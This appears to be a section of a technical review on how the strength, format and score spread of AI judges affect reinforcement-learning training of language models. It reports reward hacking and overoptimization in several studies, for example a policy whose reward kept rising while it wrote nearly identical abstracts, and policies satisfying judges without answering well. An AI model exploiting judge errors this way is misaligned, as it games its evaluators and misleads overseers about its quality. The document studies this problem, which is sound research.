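A policy that is improving produces fewer and fewer poor responses, so the judge's mistakes about poor responses matter less over time. Its mistakes about the best ones matter more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this precise for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

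new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy move further. Suppose the score is the response's percentile, from 0 to 1, in the judge's ranking of the starting policy's responses. With β = 0.1, a response at the 90th percentile gets e⁴ (about 55) times the boost of one at the 50th.

The paper's formula then gives the average true percentile of the trained policy's responses for judges that make different mistakes. One judge below ranks the worst half of the responses in reverse order, and another does the same to the best tenth.

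| β | No errors | Worst half reversed | Best tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| 0.03 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.924 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.910 |

Scrambling the judge's ranking of half of all responses does almost no harm, because the trained policy rarely writes those responses. If the judge instead ranks the best tenth in reverse, quality rises to about 0.92 and then falls back toward 0.90, while the average score the judge gives keeps rising to 0.99. This is overoptimization, even though the judge orders the other 90% perfectly. The calculation assumes that training finds the ideal solution, which real runs only approximate.

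Weak judges have trouble evaluating the best responses. These responses are rare in the starting policy's output, so few of them end up in the data that trains a reward model, and the differences between them are often subtle.

*Chasing the Tail* also tested the idea on open-ended prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics and refined them by looking for differences between two responses to the same prompt. GPT-4.1-mini judged every run, so only the rubrics differed. Training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and the table shows how often the trained policy beat the finished Qwen3-8B model.

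| Responses used to refine the rubrics | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from a better model | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four varied pairs from top models | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Rubrics that separated good responses from better ones trained better policies, but GPT-4.1 also judged which policy won, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with criteria from experts, from 0.300 without refinement to 0.351 with the four varied pairs.

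*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a weaker judge replaces a strong one. Its method, SIFT, searches for better versions of a coding agent's program rather than training a model. A judge compares the code of two versions at a time to decide which ones to develop further. The paper compares searches that used GPT-5.4 as the judge, the weaker GPT-5, or no judge, and tests the resulting agents on 89 tasks done in a computer terminal.

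| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 | No judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the judge's ranking with test scores | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |
| Pairs ordered correctly among the judge's top five | 100% | 50% | – |
| Gain of the best agent over the starting agent (points) | 7.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

Across all 20 fully tested versions, the two judges ranked about equally well. But GPT-5 ranked its own top five no better than chance, and its first choice was not the best version its search had found. A top five gives only ten pairs to compare, so this result is based on little data. The weaker judge retained 71% of the stronger judge's gain (5.3 ÷ 7.5), but that figure rests on one search per judge, and the two gains differ by about two tasks out of 89. Fu and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement in which the weaker judge makes most of the comparisons and the stronger one ranks only the leading candidates.

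## What happens when the training judge is replaced by a weaker one

Several studies have changed only the judge used in training. With a detailed rubric to grade against, smaller judges have usually trained policies about as good as larger judges have, but larger judges have mostly trained better policies when the judge has to work out what a good answer looks like.

### A 32-billion-parameter judge in place of a 235-billion one

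In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer open-ended requests. Their method narrows each vague request to a concrete scenario and then produces a rubric for it. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, wrote the rubrics and was the usual judge. To compare judges, they replaced it as judge with Qwen3-32B or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the prompts, rubrics, starting policy and training settings the same.

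The policies were tested on the hard prompts and creative writing in ArenaHard, which compares responses in pairs, and on PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks. Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator.

| Training judge | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 (+2.6) | 39.5 (+5.1) | 41.3 (+4.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 (+3.3) | 38.5 (+4.1) | 42.8 (+5.7) |
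| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 (+1.8) | 37.6 (+3.2) | 41.3 (+4.2) |
| Share of the 235B judge's gain retained by the 32B judge | 127% | 80% | 136% |

The gains are small, so these shares are imprecise. If each trained score had an error of only 1 point, the shares would be uncertain by about 62, 25 and 40 percentage points. The three gains add up to 13.1 points for the smaller judge and 11.9 for the larger one, so the smaller judge's total is 110% of the larger judge's. But the same two policies produced all three gains, so luck in one training run could have affected all three.

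The selection of training prompts affected scores at least as much as the choice of judge. The default training set includes only prompts on which the starting policy meets 20% to 50% of the rubric. When easier or harder selections were used with the 235B judge, creative-writing scores ranged from 35.1 to 39.5, a wider spread than the three judges produced. On the other two tests, the two spreads were about equal.

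The choice of evaluator mattered even more. The measured gains from training with the 235B judge were 5.5, 7.3 and 8.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, as the evaluator, but only 2.6, 5.1 and 4.2 points with Sonnet 4.6.

The policy trained with Sonnet 4.6 as judge made the smallest gains on ArenaHard, even though Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured that policy. One likely reason is that Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and more of the policy's answers ran into the length limit.

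It is also unclear how much weaker the 32B judge is. The 235B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters, so the smaller judge does more computation per token. *QUBRIC* reports how often the other two judges agreed with people on 100 rubric marks, but not how often Qwen3-32B did.

Those two judges had similar accuracy, but the 235B model was too lenient and Sonnet 4.6 was too strict. The 235B model agreed with people on 83 marks, wrongly credited 16 criteria and wrongly rejected one. Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 81, wrongly credited one and wrongly rejected 18. The policies trained with them were still similar in quality, which is plausible because uniform leniency or strictness has no effect under GRPO.

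The rubrics probably also made judging easier. The researchers prefer criteria that contain the answer, such as explaining that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. A judge can mark that criterion by looking for the statement in the response, whereas marking one that requires only a scientifically accurate explanation would take knowledge of the physics.

### Mathematics with a partial answer key

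Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, compared three judges on mathematics, so their results concern the accuracy of answers, not open-ended writing. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its solutions were divided into numbered steps, and the judge decided which rubric criteria were met and at which step. The advantage for each token had two parts:

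advantage = advantage from a correct final answer and format + adjustment for the quality of the current step

The method computes the adjustment by comparing the same step across the responses to a problem. The answer key still supplies the first part, so the policy gets a useful signal even with a poor judge. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after seeing correct and flawed solutions.

| Training reward | Judge | Average over six benchmarks |
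|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 53.40 |
| Final answer only (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | – | 67.26 |
| One rubric score per response | gpt-oss-20b | 68.96 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.86 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | Qwen3-4B | 71.00 |
| Step-wise rubric scores | gpt-oss-20b | 72.53 |

The 4-billion-parameter judge retained 92% of the gain over the untrained policy (17.60 of 19.13 points). This overstates the judge's contribution, because most of the gain would have come from training on final answers alone. The judge retained 71% of the gain over that baseline (3.74 of 5.27 points), which used the same settings apart from the reward. This is the better estimate of what the judge contributed. The smaller judge retained only 57% of the advantage over the older method of giving each response a single rubric score (2.04 of 3.57 points).

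Most of the smaller judge's deficit came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where its policy scored 58.46 and the gpt-oss-20b policy scored 64.71. The gap is 17 of 272 problems, and each policy attempted each problem only once. Without Minerva, the 71% would be 89%. On two of the other five benchmarks, the smaller judge's policy matched or beat the gpt-oss-20b policy.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards* concludes that the judge's capacity limits how much of the available gain the policy realizes. The third judge's result doesn't fit this conclusion well. Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but the policy trained with it scored 0.14 points lower. Total size may be the wrong measure here too, since all three judges use 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. The paper also gives only one score per judge and doesn't report how scores vary across training runs, so the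 differences of 1.5 to 1.7 points could partly be luck.

### Changing the judge or changing how it is asked

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study of judging formats by Zhang and colleagues, compares a weaker and a stronger training judge on open-ended questions, with repeated runs. It trained two policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge or gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies' answers on two medical tests and two science tests. In the default format, the training judge writes a critique of the response and then marks one criterion as true or false.

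| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3B | 14.0 | 26.6 | 37.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20B | 15.8 | 28.0 | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3B | 26.0 | 31.3 | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20B | 26.1 | 32.1 | 55.7 | 52.2 |

Training with the larger judge produced higher scores than training with the smaller one in seven of the eight comparisons. The average difference was 1.9 points for the older policy but less than half a point for the newer one. These results can't be used to calculate what share of the larger judge's training gain the smaller judge retains, because the paper gives untrained scores only for a smaller set of questions and under a different grading scheme.

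The researchers then changed how they asked for the verdict. The next table averages the four tests for each policy.

| Format | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20B judge | Qwen3-1.7B, 3B judge | Qwen3-1.7B, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false, critique first | 27.0 | 28.9 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| True/false, verdict first | 29.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| True/false, no critique | 28.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
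| Score from 0 to 10 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| True/false, all criteria in one call | 25.5 | 28.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

For the older policy, having the small judge give its verdict before its critique added 2.7 points, more than the 1.9 points gained by switching to the larger judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. The larger judge did best when it gave scores from 0 to 10.

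If each judge used its best format, the larger judge's lead would shrink to 0.3 points for one policy and 0.5 for the other. That comparison somewhat overstates both judges' performance, because it picks the formats by their test scores. Some of the differences are also noisy. With the verdict first, the small judge's lead of about 1 point on the older policy comes entirely from ResearchQA.

The format also changes how often two responses get the same reward. The table shows the percentage of pairs that tied over the first 80 steps of one run.

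| Policy and subject | 3B judge, critique first | 3B judge, verdict first | 20B judge, critique first | 20B judge, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 36.3% | 43.7% | 30.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 32.5% | 33.9% | 32.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 38.0% | 45.5% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 26.3% | 33.6% | 28.9% | 30.6% |

The larger judge produced fewer ties than the smaller one in both subjects when the verdict came first, but only in medicine when the critique came first. Scoring from 0 to 10 reduced ties for both judges, as expected from a finer scale. But fewer ties did not reliably mean a better policy. Putting the verdict first gave the smaller judge more ties in all four cases, yet the policies trained with it improved.

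Ties were most common when the 20B judge scored the newer policy's medical answers without writing a critique first. In that setup, 69.4% of pairs tied, and every response got the same reward in 38.8% of groups. The policy still scored 32.3 on RaR-Medicine. When the judge wrote a critique first, only 6.2% of groups had identical rewards, and the policy scored 32.1.

A judge's quality therefore depends on the format as well as the model, so researchers should measure it in the format they train with. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the training judge marks three criteria per call with little reasoning. The paper measures precision and recall in that same format, although the model could judge more carefully one criterion at a time.

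### More comparisons with rubrics

*EvoLM* (2026) tested the widest range of judge sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter policy that also wrote the rubrics. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the best policy, with an average score of 69.3%. Policies trained with larger judges scored between 66.5% and 69.0%, and the one trained with the 0.6-billion-parameter judge scored 67.9%. Using a judge over 50 times smaller than the largest therefore lowered the score only slightly, if at all. However, nearly all the benchmarks in that average have checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about writing. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' *Small Language Models as Judges*, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with a trained classifier produced a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts.

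Results on medical questions in *Judging the Judges* (2026) show how the evaluator can distort such comparisons. Policies trained with different single judges answered 3,931 HealthBench prompts, and two models graded the same responses.

| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
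| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

The policy trained with Qwen3-235B as the judge scored 2.6 points lower than the one trained with GPT-4o when GPT-4o-mini graded them, but half a point higher when the grader was GLM, which comes from a different family than any of the judges. Scores for the two policies trained with GPT judges fell the most when GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which suggests that these policies had learned preferences that the GPT models share. Under both graders, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored higher than the one trained with the larger GPT-4o.

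Judge quality still matters when the judge has a rubric. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), training with stronger judges generally produced better medical policies, but judges stronger than Qwen3-32B added little. *RubricRL* (2025), which trained a model to generate images from text, found that a 32-billion-parameter judge clearly beat judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and that OpenAI's o4-mini beat all three. One explanation for the mixed results is that a judge needs a certain level of competence to apply a rubric, and capability beyond that level adds little. That level may be higher for checking an image against a list of criteria than for finding a statement in a text.

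### Larger judges win when there is no rubric

The strongest evidence for large judges comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026). In its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, the judge receives a task and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from a set of reference answers rather than from the policy. The policy's reward is that probability, and training uses no rubric or checker.

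The judge is trained alongside the policy, and each update uses reference answers and the policy's latest attempts. As the policy stops making obvious mistakes, the judge has to detect subtler differences. If the judge becomes too accurate, the algorithm pauses its updates so that the policy can catch up.

Bou and colleagues compared judge sizes on three tasks with checkable answers. They used the checker only for evaluation. In each task, the smaller judge in the table was as large as the policy. Scores are out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

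| Task | Policy | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Trained with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6B | 86.1 ± 2.4 (0.6B) | 94.9 ± 1.6 (4B) | 93.8 ± 1.7 |
| Number puzzles solved in code | 1.7B | 71.8 ± 3.1 (1.7B) | 87.8 ± 2.3 (32B) | 85.8 ± 2.4 |
| Working out chemical formulas | 8B | 77.3 ± 2.9 (8B) | 81.6 ± 2.7 (32B) | 67.9 ± 3.3 |

The larger judge trained the better policy every time, although its lead in chemistry was only slightly larger than the uncertainty. The puzzles needed the largest judge relative to the policy. Policies trained on them with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse. A 14-billion-parameter judge worked almost as well as the checker, and a 32-billion-parameter judge, 19 times the size of the policy, surpassed the checker after 4,000 steps.

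The text gives no starting scores for these tasks, but the retained share can be at most 91% for multiplication, 82% for the puzzles and 95% for chemistry. These limits assume that the policies started at zero. When the weaker judge's policy scores lower than the stronger judge's, a higher starting score means a smaller retained share. If the puzzle policy had started at 40, for example, the share would be 67%.

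Judge size probably matters more here because the judge has to work out what makes an answer right, and it answers with a single token, without writing out any reasoning. To score the correct product of two four-digit numbers above a near miss, it must do something close to the multiplication internally. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, which may explain how a learned judge could beat the checker in chemistry. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the checker can't distinguish between them, but the judge can still score the closest one highest.

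The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to write scientific abstracts like those in a biomedical collection, without telling it the field. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that learned during training, the policy wrote varied abstracts, almost all of them biomedical. With a fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

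Haiku's judging prompt stated that the real abstracts were biomedical. Haiku also evaluated the field of the abstracts under a different prompt, and it classified most of the oyster abstracts as not biomedical. The two runs differed in more than the judge, because Haiku compared two abstracts at a time while the learning judge scored one. Haiku is probably the more capable model overall, yet the policy trained with it was much worse.

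For their hardest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals, Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with the largest judge available, which had 235 billion parameters. Biomedical researchers mistook the policy's abstracts for the real ones in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% before training. Bou and colleagues did not train a policy with a smaller judge on this task, so all their evidence on judge size comes from tasks with checkable answers.

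The best evidence for open-ended writing without a rubric is the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of three sizes that gave verdicts without reasoning. The five highest Elo ratings averaged 1467 with the 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with the 8-billion one and 1630 with the 14-billion one. On the usual Elo scale, a policy trained with the largest judge would beat one trained with the smallest in about 72% of comparisons.

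Judges that reasoned first did not follow the same order. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained a policy rated 1488, while the 14-billion-parameter judge's policy reached only 1437. All the judges had learned from the evaluator's own preferences, so the larger ones may have succeeded simply by copying those preferences more faithfully, including any that have little to do with good stories.

### Why the studies disagree

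The table sets out the comparisons for which the judge, policy and length of training are all known.

| Study and task | Judge works from | Weaker / stronger judge | Policy | Steps | Result with the weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QUBRIC*: chat, creative writing, law | Rubric | 32B / 235B | 32B | 60 | Retained 127%, 80% and 136% |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*: mathematics | Rubric, plus answer key in the reward | 4B / 20B | 8B | 200 | Retained 92%, or 71% beyond answer-only training |
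| Bou and colleagues: multiplication | Reference answers | 0.6B / 4B | 0.6B | 3,000 | Retained at most 91% |
| Bou and colleagues: puzzles | Reference answers | 1.7B / 32B | 1.7B | Up to 10,000 | Retained at most 82% |
| Bou and colleagues: chemistry | Reference answers | 8B / 32B | 8B | Up to 15,000 | Retained at most 95% |
| Raychev and colleagues: stories | Learned preferences | 4B / 14B | 4B | About 460 | 163 Elo points lower |

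The rubric is the most plausible explanation for the difference. Much of the hard work goes into writing the rubric, which a strong model had usually done before training began. In *QUBRIC* and *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*, the weaker judge still used the strong model's rubrics, so only part of the supervision became weaker.

The judge's size relative to the policy explains less. Bou and colleagues' weaker judges were as large as their policies but still fell well short on two tasks. The 4-billion-parameter judge in mathematics was half the size of its policy and retained most of the gain. In *QUBRIC*, even the weaker judge was as large as the policy and came from a newer generation of models.

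Length of training is harder to rule out. *QUBRIC* compared its judges after only 60 steps. When the same researchers trained another model, GLM-4.5-Air, its creative-writing score rose from 45.4 at step 50 to 51.6 at step 90, so 60 steps may be too few for a weaker judge's limits to show. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that as training with the weaker GPT-4o-mini judge continued, a stronger panel of judges rejected a growing proportion of the criteria it newly credited, for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

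Step counts aren't directly comparable across these methods, however, because Bou and colleagues' judges needed time to learn the task themselves. Separating the explanations would require long runs with the same two judges, with and without a rubric, which none of the studies in the table did. *QUBRIC*'s high retained shares are therefore good evidence only for short training runs in which a capable judge scores answers against rubrics written by a stronger model.

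## Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

In some of the comparisons above, the weaker judge trained the better policy. Luck may explain part of this, but the usual measure of a judge's quality also leaves out much of what matters for training.

That measure is accuracy on a benchmark of prompts with pairs of responses, one better than the other. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the better response higher, so guessing would get 50%.

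Accuracy measures only whether a judge scores the better response higher, so a judge that scores it 0.001 higher gets as much credit as one that scores it 0.5 higher. Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses. Benchmarks usually take responses from a range of models, but during training the judge scores only the current policy's responses.

### Two judges that rank alike

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, A to D, each better than the last. Two judges score them, along with a nonsense answer and an expert's answer that this policy would practically never write. (The scores are invented.)

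| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Expert's answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both judges rank all six answers correctly, so both are 100% accurate. Both also use the full scale from 0 to 1, but Judge 2 uses nearly all of it for answers that the policy doesn't write.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture this difference with a quantity called reward variance. For one prompt and one policy, it is:

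reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)²

The average weights each response by how often the policy writes it. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses, so it measures how far apart the judge's scores are. If the policy writes A to D equally often, the variance is 0.05 under Judge 1 and 0.000125 under Judge 2, which is 400 times smaller.

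The simplest training algorithms push the probability of each response up or down in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. Answer D's reward is 0.3 above the average under Judge 1 but only 0.015 above it under Judge 2, so the push toward D is 20 times weaker.

### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes improvement slow however accurate the judge is. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit:

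minimum time ∝ 1 ÷ (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance here is the starting policy's, averaged over the training prompts. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score. If everything else is equal, a variance 400 times smaller multiplies the minimum time by about 7.4, and the actual time may be longer.

The gradient gives the direction and size of the next update. The proof uses an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. The researchers also show that low variance keeps it from growing quickly, because a small gradient at the start would do little harm if it soon grew. They assume very small training steps and exact averages over all possible responses, while real training estimates these averages from a few samples.

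A further theorem compares two extreme judges. The first ranks every possible response correctly but gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so a given improvement in true quality can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly but gives one excellent response a far higher score than all the rest. Training reinforces that response, so the time needed for the same improvement depends mainly on how often the starting policy already writes it.

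Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, some judges train a policy quickly and others slowly. A more accurate judge can therefore train a worse policy without accuracy itself being harmful.

They also prove that the best judge depends on the policy. Suppose a theorem has two excellent explanations, one in words and one in algebra, and each of two judges gives a high score to only one of them. A policy that sometimes explains in words and almost never in algebra learns quickly from the judge that rewards words and hardly at all from the other. A policy with the opposite habit learns faster from the judge that rewards algebra. This holds even when both policies start with the same average quality, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every policy.

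The theorems about extreme judges and different policies assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response. Unlike a language model, such a policy can't generalize from one response to a similar one, so experiments are needed to test whether the results also hold for language models.

### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on general chat prompts. They used a strong reward model called ArmoRM as a proxy for true quality because human grading would have been expensive. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many comparisons used the policy's own responses instead of other models'. A sixth judge ranked responses as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together, and the seventh was ArmoRM itself. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing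 variances.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's rankings, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

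Training with the judge that had perfect rankings but little separation between scores improved true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate judges. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality in this experiment. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses.

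The imperfect judges' advantage was that they improved the policy faster. In long enough training runs, true quality levelled off sooner with an imperfect judge and could fall because of reward hacking. More accurate judges also tended to keep the policy closer to its starting point at any given level of true quality. A high-variance judge may therefore produce a better policy than a more accurate judge after a short run, but a worse one after a long run.

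The negative correlations cover only the six judges other than ArmoRM, one of which has perfect accuracy by design and the lowest variance. Among the other five, those with higher reward variance are also more accurate on the policy's own responses, so their results don't establish which of the two helped the policy. Accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading about which judge will train a better policy, since it was lowest for the judge with the highest variance.

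High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. The best judge differed between policies, as the theory predicts, and wasn't always the most accurate one. In the Pythia experiment, an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain, higher than either had alone.

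### What GRPO's division changes

The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which removes the difference between the two invented judges above.

| Answer | Judge 1, reward minus mean | Judge 2, reward minus mean | Advantage with either judge |
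|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.015 | −1.34 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| C | +0.10 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| D | +0.30 | +0.015 | +1.34 |

Under GRPO, a judge that only compresses its scores into a narrower range does no harm if the scores are exact, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. But this division can't help when every response gets the same score, and it magnifies noise.

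Suppose each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, perhaps because the judge reacts to irrelevant details of wording. Real differences in quality then account for 99% of the variance in Judge 1's scores but only 24% of the variance in Judge 2's. Judge 2 would score D above C 64% of the time. A policy trained on Judge 2's scores would then take full-sized steps determined mostly by noise.

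The division also gives every prompt the same influence on the update, even one where the judge's scores barely differ. Without it, prompts where the scores differ widely would dominate.

Razin and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant raises the variance but also amplifies noise, and in preliminary runs it didn't change their results. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training reward models to leave a larger margin between good and bad responses. They also report that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO. With GRPO, though, the absolute spread of rewards probably matters less than its size relative to the judge's errors.

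### Larger probe judges and a worse policy

In *Small Language Models as Judges* (August 2026), Xie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between judge accuracy and training results with rubrics. They trained the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on science questions with each of five judges. Four were probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Xie and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model the question, the response and one criterion, and took the hidden state at the last token. They trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict from this hidden state whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. The Qwen3 model doesn't change and never writes a verdict. Labelling the 500 responses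 for the probe in their main run cost about $2.43.

The fifth judge was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote a yes-or-no verdict for each criterion. All policies trained for 800 steps with GRPO, and GPT-4o graded them on 100 held-out questions. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o as macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score | 95% interval |
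|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Larger probes agree more with GPT-4o, but the trained policy's score peaks with the 1.7B-parameter probe and then falls. The policy gained 0.411 with the 1.7B probe and 0.274 with the 8B probe, so if the 8B probe counts as the stronger judge, the weaker one retained 150% of its gain. The judge that wrote its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o least, but its policy also scored higher than the 8B probe's.

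Some of these differences are too small to trust. Each judge trained only one policy, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test questions. That choice alone is unlikely to explain the 1.7B probe's lead of 0.137 over the 8B probe, but the 1.7B probe's leads of about 0.05 over the 4B probe and the written verdicts could easily be chance. The agreement figures are also only approximate for the judges used in training, because Xie and colleagues fitted those probes separately, on fewer labels.

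Once agreement with GPT-4o reaches about 0.85, higher agreement may not mean higher accuracy. When GPT-5 marked about 100 responses, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.853, roughly the same as the 4B probe's on the probe's own test set. A probe that agrees with GPT-4o more closely than GPT-5 does may have learned some of GPT-4o's biases.

### Scores that bunch at the top

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes did worse because they gave nearly every response a score close to the maximum. They checked eight groups of four responses per judge at the end of training.

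| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe gave responses nearly identical scores, so its rewards carried little information about which responses were better. If the run used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the policy would have kept taking full-sized steps based on score differences of about 0.0005.

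Saturation may also be a result of the problem rather than its cause. The 8B probe gave the policy's training responses almost perfect marks, while GPT-4o gave the policy 0.506 on the test questions. GPT-4o gave a zero to one answer that contained repeated chat-formatting text. A policy that had learned to satisfy the probe without answering well would produce the same pattern. Measurements from the end of training can't separate these explanations, but measurements from the first few hundred steps could, because if saturation is the cause, the scores should bunch together before the policy falls behind.

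Spread doesn't fully predict the results either. The written verdicts had about three times the spread of the 1.7B probe's scores, but the policy trained on the verdicts did no better.

Prompted judges can saturate too. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had the largest Qwen3 model rate responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. Like Liu and colleagues, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability. When the judge reasoned first, on 88% of prompts it put essentially all its probability on a single rating for every quality of both responses. This removed small distinctions between responses, and ties rose from none to 11.3%. Reasoning also made the judge slightly less accurate, as its agreement with the dataset's preference labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

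Xie and colleagues also had team members compare answers from the policy trained with the 1.7B probe and the untrained policy, without knowing which was which. On 100 questions, they preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times, called 13 pairs ties and were unsure about 9. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy on 80 of the same pairs. It agreed with the person in 69 of the 72 cases where both had a preference. The comparison confirms that training with the small probe improved the answers, but it doesn't test whether the small probe trained a better policy than the larger ones, because people didn't compare those policies.

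### Earlier signs of a loose link

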